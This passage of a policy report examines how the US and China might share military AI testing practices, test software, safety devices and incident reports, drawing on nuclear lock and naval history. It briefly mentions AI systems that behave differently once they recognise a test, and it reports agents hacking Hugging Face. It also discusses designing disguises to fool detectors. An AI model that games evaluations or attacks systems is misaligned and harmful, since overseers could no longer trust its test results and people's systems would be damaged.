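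The second success is the November 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. Kahl told the Brookings event that the dialogue had revealed agreement on this aim before the two presidents endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, went further and traced the statement to the glossary, published less than three months earlier.

That overstates the glossary's role. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, note that the United States had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. American officials then publicly urged China and Russia to follow. The dialogue may have helped persuade China, but the United States had already settled its own position.

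There is even less evidence that the experts' work has affected testing. The American participants discussed their plans with Pentagon officials before the Thailand round, but neither government appears to have adopted the 22 practices. The US strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed, which is hard to reconcile with the precautionary principle. The two governments now have their own plan to exchange testing practices, and the experts' work may have contributed to it, but the plan isn't evidence that anyone is testing more.

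### Would general practices change anything?

Critics can reasonably object that the practices are too general to affect what a navy does. Nearly every sentence in the white paper is about what governments or test plans "should" do, and few navies would admit to ignoring realistic data or human operators. US military manuals already include much of this guidance. An American programme manager who wanted to shorten a test could still do so while accepting the whole white paper.

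Who attends these meetings may be part of the reason. Camp and Bachman note that most US–China dialogues on AI rely on people with foreign policy or military backgrounds and include too few technical and industry experts. Former diplomats and generals can agree on principles such as continual testing, but engineers are needed to agree on technical details such as a formula for fog.

Some experts see loose guidelines as the realistic choice. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October 2026 discussion at which James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because he thought negotiators lacked the data they would need. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding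 either side. One of his examples was how to test AI systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. Such a problem suits level 3, because a country that solves it alone still has to worry about the other's systems.

General wording also made agreement possible, and a navy can tighten it later. Under the practice on continual testing, it could require the wake test from the earlier example before every release, using at least 100 vessels without a wake, in clear air and in fog. Such a rule sets both a process (no release without a score) and a method (how to score), and reveals no results or pass marks. Outsiders still couldn't see whether the navy followed the rule, but the navy's own auditors could, and they would have a specific requirement to check. The white paper is a reasonable first draft for such rules, but it won't have much effect until somebody writes them.

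### Who learns more?

If one side is much worse at testing, it may do most of the learning in any talks. Many Americans would assume that side is China, and the former official in DefenseScoop said openly that the Americans wanted to pass on information. If China learns that weapons need realistic tests, one drawback for the United States may be better Chinese weapons.

The US seems to give up little by discussing the practices in the white paper. Chinese engineers could already read the US manuals, which are public and more detailed. They might still learn something from conversation, such as which of a hundred recommended steps experienced testers consider indispensable, but that would add little to what the Pentagon has put online.

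The United States may well gain more from a mutual exchange of process descriptions. At the Brookings event, Schneider said that Washington had published and discussed its policies on military AI, while the Americans were "still waiting" for something similar from China. If both countries published what the white paper asks for, American readers would learn more, because Chinese readers would already know much of the American material. The former officials Chow quotes value AI talks for this kind of insight. By the same reasoning, China has less to gain from agreeing, which could help explain why Sun is in no hurry.

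It is also less clear than before which side is weaker. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese AI models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. These scores suggest that Chinese engineers could work out most published testing ideas without help, though civilian benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a navy tests its drones.

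The worry is more serious for unpublished methods. Suppose an American tester has found a quick way to search for the images that a ship detector handles worst. If she explains it in a seminar, Chinese engineers can use it to fix their own detectors, and perhaps to look for disguises that defeat American ones.

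## Software tools and safety devices

Tools are the fourth level of exchange. They include software for testing AI systems and devices that stop people from misusing a weapon. If a tester gave Chinese engineers her program instead of explaining her method, they wouldn't have to write the code themselves. The best-known safety device is the coded lock on a nuclear bomb. More than one foreign government has wanted these locks from the United States.

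### A tool and the tests loaded into it

A testing tool automates the repetitive work of a test. It feeds inputs to a model, often after altering them, then records and scores the outputs. People still have to supply the questions or images and decide what counts as a good answer.

Inspect, a program for testing language models, keeps the parts of a test separate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, released it to the public in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, a test has three main components. The dataset is a table of questions, with correct answers or notes on grading. The solver puts each question to the model, and may also ask it to reason step by step or criticise its first answer. The scorer grades the result. In AISI's introductory example, the questions are short stories about people who move boots and sweaters around a house,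 and the model has to keep track of who knows what. If someone replaced those stories with questions about building a weapon, the same software would run a very sensitive test.

A government can therefore publish the program and keep its most sensitive questions private. UK AISI also offers more than 200 ready-made tests, but its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes them as a companion project drawn mostly from open benchmarks.

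Singapore launched a similar program, Project Moonshot, on 31 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). The program combines benchmarks with red teaming, and the AI Verify Foundation develops it for companies that want to check an application before and after release. Bucknall and colleagues note that an international network of AI safety institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot in a pilot test. Each program came from a single country, so the institutes didn't have to design a tool together before sharing one.

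Both programs are for language models, so neither would be much use for the ship detector on a patrol drone.

### The Pentagon's open test software

The US military has released software that would suit the detector. The software comes from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which is part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, different military programmes were each writing their own test tools, with little assurance that the tools were mature or would work together. JATIC was meant to fix this.

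CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides, limits JATIC to testing models, not whole weapons, partly because such tools are useful for many different missions. It began with software that classifies images or finds objects in them. These are some of the tools, with invented uses from the strait:

| Tool | What it does | What it could show about a ship detector |
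|---|---|---|
| DataEval, bias tools | Look for correlations in a dataset that a model might use as a shortcut | That nearly every ship in the training images has a wake |
| DataEval, shift tool | Compares training images with images from service | That the strait in winter looks unlike the summer photographs |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Adds haze, glare, vibration or water drops to images | How much haze makes the detector miss half the warships |
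| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Supplies known attacks on models, and defences | Whether a printed pattern can hide a hull |

The descriptions of the DataEval tools come from OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*. The first tool might have caught the problem with anchored trawlers before anyone trained a model.

In February 2024 the slides listed eleven tools, five of them already open-source. To get the current collection, a tester needed an email address from the military, the government or certain federally backed research centres. The Natural Robustness Toolkit wasn't among the five, but its developer, the software company Kitware, now offers it to anyone, according to the company's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*. MAITE, the library that lets such tools work together, is also public, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Welcome to MAITE's documentation!* lists releases from May 2023 to September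 2025.

JATIC still exists, and CDAO's *Analytic Tools* lists its users as military programmes, research laboratories, industry and academia. But CDAO, which used to report to the deputy secretary of defense, now sits under the department's chief technology officer. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work, while Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said the change would let the office "move much more quickly" (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)). The Pentagon has also asked companies for a new system, Mystic Depot, to test newly released AI models against benchmarks for particular missions. ExecutiveGov reports that it should also measure whether people and machines do better together than either does alone. Such a system's benchmarks would be much more sensitive than anything in the table.

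### What a tool reveals

A general-purpose tool reveals little about its owner. Kitware's *Explanations* lists simulations of haze, air turbulence, extreme light, vibration and water on the lens. Anyone who puts a camera on a boat or an aircraft has to deal with these conditions, so a Chinese engineer would learn almost nothing about the US Navy from the list.

A rival can download the toolkit, but not always the files that people load into it. In March 2026 Kitware was due to show a naval conference how simulated water drops affect models that detect objects at sea. Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2025), which the company updates, notes that this work used non-public data, so a rival cannot download the images or, presumably, the models that failed.

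Even a settings file can give away a lot. Kitware's toolkit can imitate a particular camera if the user enters details such as its focal length. Suppose Navy A sends Navy B a copy of its test software, and forgets to remove a file describing a camera with a focal length of 100 millimetres and pixels 5 micrometres wide. The number of pixels that a boat covers in the image is roughly:

N = (L × f) / (d × p)

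Here L is the boat's length, f the focal length, d the distance and p the width of a pixel. If B's engineers know that a detector needs about 20 pixels to recognise a boat, they can solve for the distance. For a boat 10 metres long:

d = (10 × 0.1) / (20 × 0.000005) = 10,000 metres

The file contains no test results or pictures, but B can now reasonably estimate that A's drones can't recognise a small boat more than ten kilometres away.

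If A shares a tool it has tuned to one weapon, the tool's settings could reveal A's plans and the weapon's weaknesses to B. The default haze levels would suggest the weather in which A expects to fight. If the tool had a special routine for low wooden boats covered in nets, B might guess that A's detector had trouble with them. A could remove these details, but the tool would then be close to the public version, which B can already download.

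Capability transfer is harder to remove because testing is part of how engineers improve a model. The JATIC slides present this as an advantage. Engineers can use test scores to choose a model's settings, find mislabelled training images and decide what data to collect next. B could use A's tool for the same purposes.

A rival can also adapt civilian tools. OpenSBT, an open-source program for automated driving, searches for traffic situations in which a car's emergency brakes fail. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that the same search could look for jamming or deceptive signals that defeat a drone's navigation or its ability to identify targets. The paper does not test this idea, but it is plausible because the search needs only a simulator and a performance score to lower. The danger is that such a program finds weaknesses in whatever model someone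 connects to it. If B had a copy of A's detector, or a good imitation, it could use the program to design disguises that fool the detector.

As with a test method, how much A gives up by sharing a tool depends on what B could build alone. B's engineers might need only a few weeks to write a simple haze simulator.

### Cheaper tests, but no proof of testing

Tools are worth sharing because they make tests cheaper. Kitware's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* points out that collecting images of every condition costs too much and is sometimes impossible. Suppose B has $150,000 for testing and each sea trial costs $30,000, so it can test five conditions. If a simulator can test a condition for $1,000, B can screen forty conditions and still afford sea trials of the worst three.

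That test programme is better only if B holds the three trials. Its admirals might look at forty simulated results, decide that the drone has been tested enough, skip the trials and keep the other 110,000 dollars. Kitware warns against using the toolkit this way, because it is meant to show where testers should look more closely, not to replace operational testing.

Better tools can save test teams months of work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and said that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". Test teams need other equipment too, and AISI later published a guide to its own, including safe places to run untrusted code and ways to track who uses which model. According to the guide, teams tend to build these from scratch and rarely write them down.

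The testers' skill matters even more. The first problem CDAO listed in 2024 was that the Pentagon's own AI testers lacked maturity and knowledge of the field. The tools were meant to get people without AI expertise 80 to 90 percent of the way to a solution. A navy with inexperienced testers would probably gain more from the tools if they came with some training, although a visiting instructor can give away information that a program can't.

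A tool provides only weak reassurance, because A can't tell from B's copy of the software whether B has ever run it. Inspect keeps a detailed log of each test, and military software could do the same. But a log from B would be data (level 5), and A still couldn't be sure it came from the model on B's drones.

Two navies that write their own software from the same written method may count a partly hidden ship differently and get different scores for the same model. Running the same program would settle hundreds of such small choices without negotiation, so their results would measure the same thing if they ever decided to compare them. Open code also lets each side inspect what it installs, which makes a hidden backdoor less likely.

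### A lock for nuclear weapons

People usually cite the permissive action link, or PAL, as an example of sharing safety technology with an enemy. A PAL is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The United States developed it when many American weapons were stationed in allied European countries, and officials worried that a rogue officer might use one or an allied government might seize one.

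In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for US nuclear weapons in Europe. Many officers disliked them because a jammed lock could disable a weapon in a crisis. The earliest PALs were little more than three-number combination locks, some of which only closed off the control panel. Later ones used electronic codes of four, six and eventually twelve digits, and shut down after too many wrong guesses.

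Without that last feature, a thief who tries one four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 possibilities in about 28 hours. If the weapon locks after five wrong tries, the thief's chance of guessing the code is 1 in 2,000. With six digits it is 1 in 200,000. An engineer in any country could use this idea without knowing anything about American bombs.

The United States developed coded locks for nuclear weapons, called permissive action links (PALs), but did not use them everywhere. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some tactical weapons still had no PALs. In 1981 just over half of US nuclear weapons had only mechanical locks, and the military did not finish replacing them until 1987. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that the Air Force had for years set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The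 Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, but this does not fully answer Blair's claim, which was about how the code was set. A rival who knew only that the United States had invented the locks would have badly overestimated how many weapons they protected.

### What the United States told the Soviet Union

Accounts differ on how much of this technology the Soviet Union received. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Imbrie and Kania, in a CSET article, say only that the United States "developed and offered to share" the locks during the Cold War. Some other accounts date an American offer to 1971 and add that the Soviet Union developed a similar system.

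These accounts differ less than they seem to. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early PALs were simple enough to describe without compromising secrets about the weapons, so by "designs" they probably mean an explanation of how such a lock works. None of the accounts describes Americans delivering a working lock or helping to fit one inside a Soviet warhead, so citing PALs as a case of the United States giving its enemy a finished safety device overstates the evidence. Together, the accounts show at most that Washington was willing to explain the idea, and may have done so as early as the 1960s, and that Soviet engineers built their own locks.

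Sharing weapons locks with the Soviet Union was in the United States' own interest, because locks on American weapons could not stop a rogue Soviet officer from starting a war.

### Requests from China and Pakistan

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and brought home a Chinese request for PAL technology. Officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts the episode in his memoir, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). China reportedly asked again in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration turned it down for fear of revealing too much about how American warheads work.

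Hecker made his own attempt in 1994, when he proposed working with Chinese laboratories on several subjects, including weapons safety, in which his hosts had shown particular interest. He and his colleagues had concluded that China relied on strict procedures, not built-in safety features, to keep its weapons safe. As far as they could tell, an accidental explosion at one point in a Chinese warhead might set off a nuclear blast, which American designers try to rule out. By then they also thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. The State Department restricted the collaboration to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Even that collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

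Hecker thinks the caution was excessive, but he also gives a reason for it. Chinese scientists told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. During his visit in October 1994, they carried out a test without telling him. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, that test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later made missiles with several warheads possible. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate a safer explosive. An American official who approved "safety" cooperation could not have been sure whether it would help make Chinese weapons safer or more advanced.

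After 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The United States decided it could not legally supply PALs, and Pakistani officials feared that they would contain a hidden American "kill switch". The United States instead spent about 100 million dollars on help such as training, helicopters and night-vision equipment, and Pakistan is thought to have built its own locks.

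### Why the idea was easier to share than the design

A combination lock on a control panel can stay the same whatever is inside the bomb, but a modern permissive action link (PAL) sits deep within the weapon, where thieves can't easily cut around it. To explain in detail how a PAL works, American engineers would have to describe the parts next to it, and a reader who understood the design might also find a way to bypass it. The recipient would have a similar problem, because fitting a PAL to its warhead would require its engineers to show the Americans their own design.

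Under an arrangement called "negative guidance" in the early 1970s, French scientists reportedly described their work on locks for nuclear weapons, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The Americans didn't have to hand over a design, but each warning still gave France some information, and France had to reveal its own plans. France could accept that because it was an ally, but two rival navies might not.

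Test software for military AI resembles PALs in this respect. A can explain how to simulate haze, or even give B a general program, more safely than it can share the version with its own cameras and targets in it. Beyond that the comparison is weak. A PAL doesn't make a bomb explode any better, while a good test tool helps engineers build a better detector. Bucknall and colleagues give a similar example from language models: training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer, but also more useful. (PALs weren't entirely neutral either, since they made it easier for the United States to spread its weapons across Europe.)

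Safety devices and software tools also protect against different dangers. A PAL stops someone from using a weapon without permission, whereas the navies in the strait mostly fear that a drone will make a mistake on a patrol its commander properly ordered. An engineer can check a lock by entering wrong codes, but there is no equally simple check for a model, which may fail on one ship in fifty and may change with each update.

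Imbrie and Kania suggest failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms as possible modern counterparts. They acknowledge that such an exchange could be one-sided or open to exploitation, and propose that experts first work out what each country is willing to share. A failsafe for the drones could be a small radar, separate from the camera and its model, that stops the engine whenever anything solid is too close ahead. The idea can be described on one page and wouldn't help B's drones find warships. A should keep the exact stopping distance secret, or B could use a few floating barrels to halt A's drones. B's engineers would still have to test at sea whether the radar detects a small wooden boat.

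## Failure and incident reports

Engineers won't find every fault in a drone during sea trials, and they will discover some only when it hits something. The data level (level 5) consists of records of such failures and the test data that engineers collect on purpose.

People who propose sharing "incident reports" often mean different things. Suppose one of Navy A's drones runs into an anchored trawler at dusk. Navy A could warn Navy B's ships at once that a damaged drone is adrift, or explain weeks later why the drone failed to detect the trawler. It could also pass on the lesson without mentioning the collision, or share only a yearly count of incidents that includes it.

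| Kind of report | An invented example | How it helps Navy B | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent notice | A drone near the north buoy isn't obeying orders, and A doesn't intend an attack | B's ships keep clear and don't start a fight | That A has lost control of a drone, where and when |
| Account of the cause | The detector missed an unlit trawler with no wake, at dusk, from 300 metres | B's engineers can look for the same fault | Conditions in which A's drones fail |
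| General lesson | Detectors trained mostly on moving ships can miss still ones | B can look for the fault, with more work | Little, if B can't tell whose system failed |
| Statistics | Six collisions in 12,000 hours at sea | B gets nothing to fix, but some idea of the danger | How reliable A's drones are |

Only the urgent notice can stop an accident from turning into a battle while it is happening. The information it reveals also goes out of date quickly, since nobody can use a drone's position a week later. But A could abuse the notice by sending a drone to attack and calling it a runaway, so B's captain would be foolish to hold fire just because of a message. A can make the notice more believable by adding that B may shoot the drone down if it comes too close, because an attacker wouldn't want to invite B to destroy its weapon, whereas an honest navy would lose only a drone it can't control.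 B might prefer to pull the drone from the water and take it apart, so A should send its own recovery ship quickly.

B can use a general lesson without trusting A, because it can test its own detector on pictures of stationary ships. If the lesson is false, B loses only a few days. B can't check A's collision statistics this way, and even honest statistics can mislead. If A reports six collisions in 12,000 hours and B reports two in 1,000, A has had three times as many collisions but only a quarter of B's rate. A's rate will also rise if its sailors start to report scrapes that they used to keep quiet about, even though its drones are no worse.

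Removing a system's identity also gives A only limited protection. With only two kinds of drone in A's navy, B can narrow a failure down to one of two systems. If B receives the lesson about stationary ships a month after fishermen complained of a collision, it will easily guess which incident the lesson came from.

### A rival can arrange the accident

To avoid A's failure, B needs to know the conditions that led to it, and B may be able to recreate those conditions in front of A's drones. Suppose A's detector misses half of the unlit, motionless boats it meets at dusk, and one encounter in 200 involves such a boat. The chance of this failure in an ordinary encounter is:

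0.5 × 1/200 = 0.0025

B can leave a boat motionless at dusk whenever it likes. Once it has read the report, it can arrange encounters in which the chance of failure is 0.5, which is 200 times the earlier rate of 1 in 400. A may have reasonably decided that the fault could wait for the next version of the model, but after sharing the report it has to deal with the fault sooner.

B can exploit a fault only if it can create the conditions that trigger it and would gain from the result. It can't trigger a fault that appears only in the glare of a volcanic sunset. It could put one of its own trawlers in a drone's path, but would gain little from the collision. It would gain much more by leaving a missile boat motionless at dusk, when A's drones would probably overlook it. The same fault would cause the collision and hide the missile boat, so the officer who clears the report for release has to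 consider what else the fault would let someone do, not just the accident that prompted the report.

### Can a navy make its reports safer?

A state could report a fault only after repairing it. Security researchers similarly tell a software maker about a flaw in private and usually publish the details later, often after 90 days, so that the maker has time to issue a fix.

This works less well for a learned model, because programmers can't find the faulty line and correct it. A's engineers would add pictures of still boats at dusk to the training images and retrain the model. The retrained model might find trawlers but still miss barges, or become worse at recognising ferries. Weaknesses to deliberate attacks are particularly hard to fix. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences against adversarial inputs and got round six completely and one partially.

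Suppose retraining cuts the share of still boats that A's detector misses from 50 percent to 5. The fault now causes a failure in only one ordinary encounter in 4,000, and A might call it repaired. But if B makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, its chance of getting at least one boat past the drones is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

In practice B might do better, because it could find one boat that works and reuse it. A partial repair therefore protects A much better against bad luck than against an opponent who keeps trying. A also has to install the new model on every drone before it sends the report, and in the meantime B's drones may be running into trawlers for the same reason.

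Another reply is to report only failures common to a whole technique. Published research already describes how ship detectors can rely on wakes, so B would learn little about A's particular model from a report of that failure. B would learn that the problem occurs at sea, which might persuade its engineers to run a test they had been putting off. B's own drones probably share the weakness, so B has a reason to repair it as well as to exploit it. But there may be no known repair for a weakness common to a whole technique, in which case A can't follow both pieces of advice.

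Delaying a report helps if models change quickly. Suppose A retrains its detector every six months, and a fault has a 30 percent chance of surviving each retraining. The chance that the fault remains after a year is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. But B's sailors have then gone a year without the warning. Delay also doesn't help much if the fault lies in a camera that will stay in service for a decade. An urgent notice can't wait for a repair or for the delay to end.

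The two navies could also exchange reports of equal sensitivity, so that each has something to lose if the other exploits what it learns. But neither can judge the other's report before reading it, and B might send something trivial. The navies could start with minor faults and stop if one side keeps sending worthless reports. They would still have to agree on what counts as equal. The same fault matters more to a navy with 500 drones than to one with 50. The seriousness of an accident is a poor guide to how sensitive the report is, since a fatal collision can have a cause that reveals little, such as a loose cable, and a harmless near miss can reveal the fleet's worst weakness.

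For most faults in its military AI, a state would do best to fix what it can and then share a general lesson. It has little reason to volunteer a full account of the cause unless the accident hurt someone from the rival state.

### Who investigates?

The participants in the track-two exercise faced that case when a faulty algorithm killed a pilot and nobody believed it was an accident. A general lesson about pattern recognition would hardly have satisfied the pilot's government, which would want to know what had gone wrong and who was responsible.

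The former US official who described the exercise to DefenseScoop also thought neither China nor the United States was likely to let the other's government lead an investigation into its military. China wouldn't invite the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, to examine one of its weapons. The victim's country would therefore have to trust the other side to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The official thought standards for such investigations could be one of the most practical parts of the experts' work.

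Those standards appear in the 2024 white paper as one of its 22 practices. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* proposes that governments and international agencies consider common standards for "high consequence incidents" during exercises or operations. The standards would have four parts:

1. which types of incident, and how severe, should lead to an investigation, and whether it should take place inside or outside the country's own jurisdiction
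2. how investigators should work, including their access to secret information about the system and what they may publish
3. how to limit the damage and correct the fault
4. how much to disclose about the incident, the investigation and the repair

The white paper leaves all four for governments to decide. Suppose A's drone sinks one of B's patrol boats. The navies might have agreed beforehand that any death or the loss of a crewed vessel requires an investigation. A's own investigators would run it, with full access to the drone's logs, and would keep the model's weaknesses secret. A would ground all its drones that use that model until the investigation ended. B would receive a timeline of what the drone did, the general type of fault, and notice of when A planned to use the drones again.

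Such a rule could prevent some safety cuts, which an ordinary exchange of lessons might not. A couldn't quietly send the same model back to sea the next morning without breaking a specific promise. B's radar operators could see whether the drones had stayed in port, but not whether the repair worked. The rule would leave a gap in A's patrols, and B would know how long it lasted. In a crisis, A might be unwilling to accept that.

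The white paper's reporting trigger covers exercises as well as operations, so it would apply even if A's drone sank one of A's own boats during an exercise. B would probably never learn of such an accident otherwise, but the lesson could save lives on B's side if A shared it.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a way to tell each other about AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed the idea of an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it.

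On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Bessent*, 2026). Bessent compared it to other cross-border activity, in which he thought more transparency was important, but didn't explain how it would work. The proposal did not cover export controls on computer chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

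The two governments reached an agreement within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the ordinary term and promises the exchange "in November 2026". The two accounts of the arrangement otherwise match closely.

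The American side also set limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026, and other reports of the speech). The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026, summarising the text the Treasury released). An exchange of testing practices would belong at levels 2 and 3, and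 an alert at level 5. Both were still plans, and China's public summary of the agreement didn't mention testing.

It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. A week after the speech, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi talked about AI there on 19 November. Bessent described the results the next day, but Reuters' report of his remarks mentioned only the pledge on military decisions, not the channel or a session of the Dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

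### What should set off an alert?

The two governments haven't publicly said which incidents would justify using the channel or what an alert should contain, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November they still hadn't said who would staff it or what either country should do after receiving an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical event for an attack (cited in EconoTimes).

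A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how much more specific such a rule can be. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

A threshold is harder to set for AI. Suppose A's drones lose contact with base 40 times a month, usually for a minute or two. If A reports every case, B's duty officer will soon stop paying attention, and B will learn how unreliable A's radio links are. If A reports only drones that have been out of contact for 15 minutes and are heading towards one of B's ships, it might send one alert a month. But a fast drone covers more than ten kilometres in 15 minutes, so the alert could come too late. The navies could agree on a shorter time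 near each other's ships and a longer one elsewhere.

A communication channel also needs someone to answer it. In 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Lim and Kok recall. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the new mechanism needs designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. He thought it could work without much trust, because the two countries would only have to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, was less sure that the two countries would use it effectively.

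The previous official channel on AI between the US and China did not survive the change of US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. For the Geneva talks in May 2024, which focused on military uses of AI, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. An incident channel would be more durable if permanent duty officers ran it and practised using it.

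### Would it cover a drone?

Neither government has said whether the channel covers military systems. Bessent's phrase in September, "national security", is broad enough to include them, but most of the other evidence suggests the negotiators were thinking of civilian models. China's commerce ministry said the September AI talks took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and He, who led the talks, are responsible for economic policy. Bessent's later remarks about testing models "before release" also fit a company's chatbot better than a drone's ship detector.

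A recent incident suggests what the channel might be for. Lim and Kok note that in July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. OpenAI would probably have known the answer before the US government did, but Harjani points out that the plan doesn't yet involve companies.

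Military accidents may belong outside the AI channel. Xinhua lists a separate agreement by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also treats the AI channel and the military work as separate outcomes. The military channel seems more natural for a drone collision, since a naval officer would know whom to ask about a missing drone. But Xinhua's description of the military agreement doesn't mention AI. If a commercial model steers a military drone into a Chinese frigate, the two sides might expect the alert to come through different channels. The governments could avoid this by naming one office in each capital that must accept any alert and pass it on.

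### Incidents at sea

The US and Soviet navies faced a similar problem with crewed ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It barred their ships from aiming guns or missiles at each other in mock attacks and required them to keep a safe distance when following one another. The navies also agreed to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, and to meet every year to review how the rules were working.

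By most accounts, serious incidents became much rarer. Part of the reason is that neither navy wanted to lose ships in an accident, and both had captains who took risks. The yearly meetings also let naval officers discuss particular encounters with little publicity. These meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War, with a delay in 1985. The agreement couldn't prevent a deliberate collision. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their presence there.

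The officers could also discuss an incident without revealing much, because both crews had usually seen what happened. An American officer could complain that a Soviet destroyer had crossed his bow without asking how its steering gear worked. The navies in the strait could do the same for any behaviour visible from outside. They could exchange tracks of a near miss between a drone and a frigate, agree which craft should have turned, and ask the drone's owner to correct the drone's behaviour. The United States and China already have non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, agreed in 2014, which could be a starting point.

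But if a drone turns the wrong way because its detector mistook a frigate for a fishing boat, the other navy can see only the turn. In 1972 a navy could also discipline a reckless captain, and he would remember it. To stop a drone from repeating an error, engineers have to find the cause and change the model, and the drone's owner may not want to discuss the cause or the change.

### Confidential reports in aviation

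American aviation has a way to collect reports of failures that people would rather hide. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. The crew told their company, which warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

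The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports, and NASA issues alerts when it sees a hazard that needs fixing. Because the reports are voluntary, NASA warns readers not to use them to estimate how often something happens.

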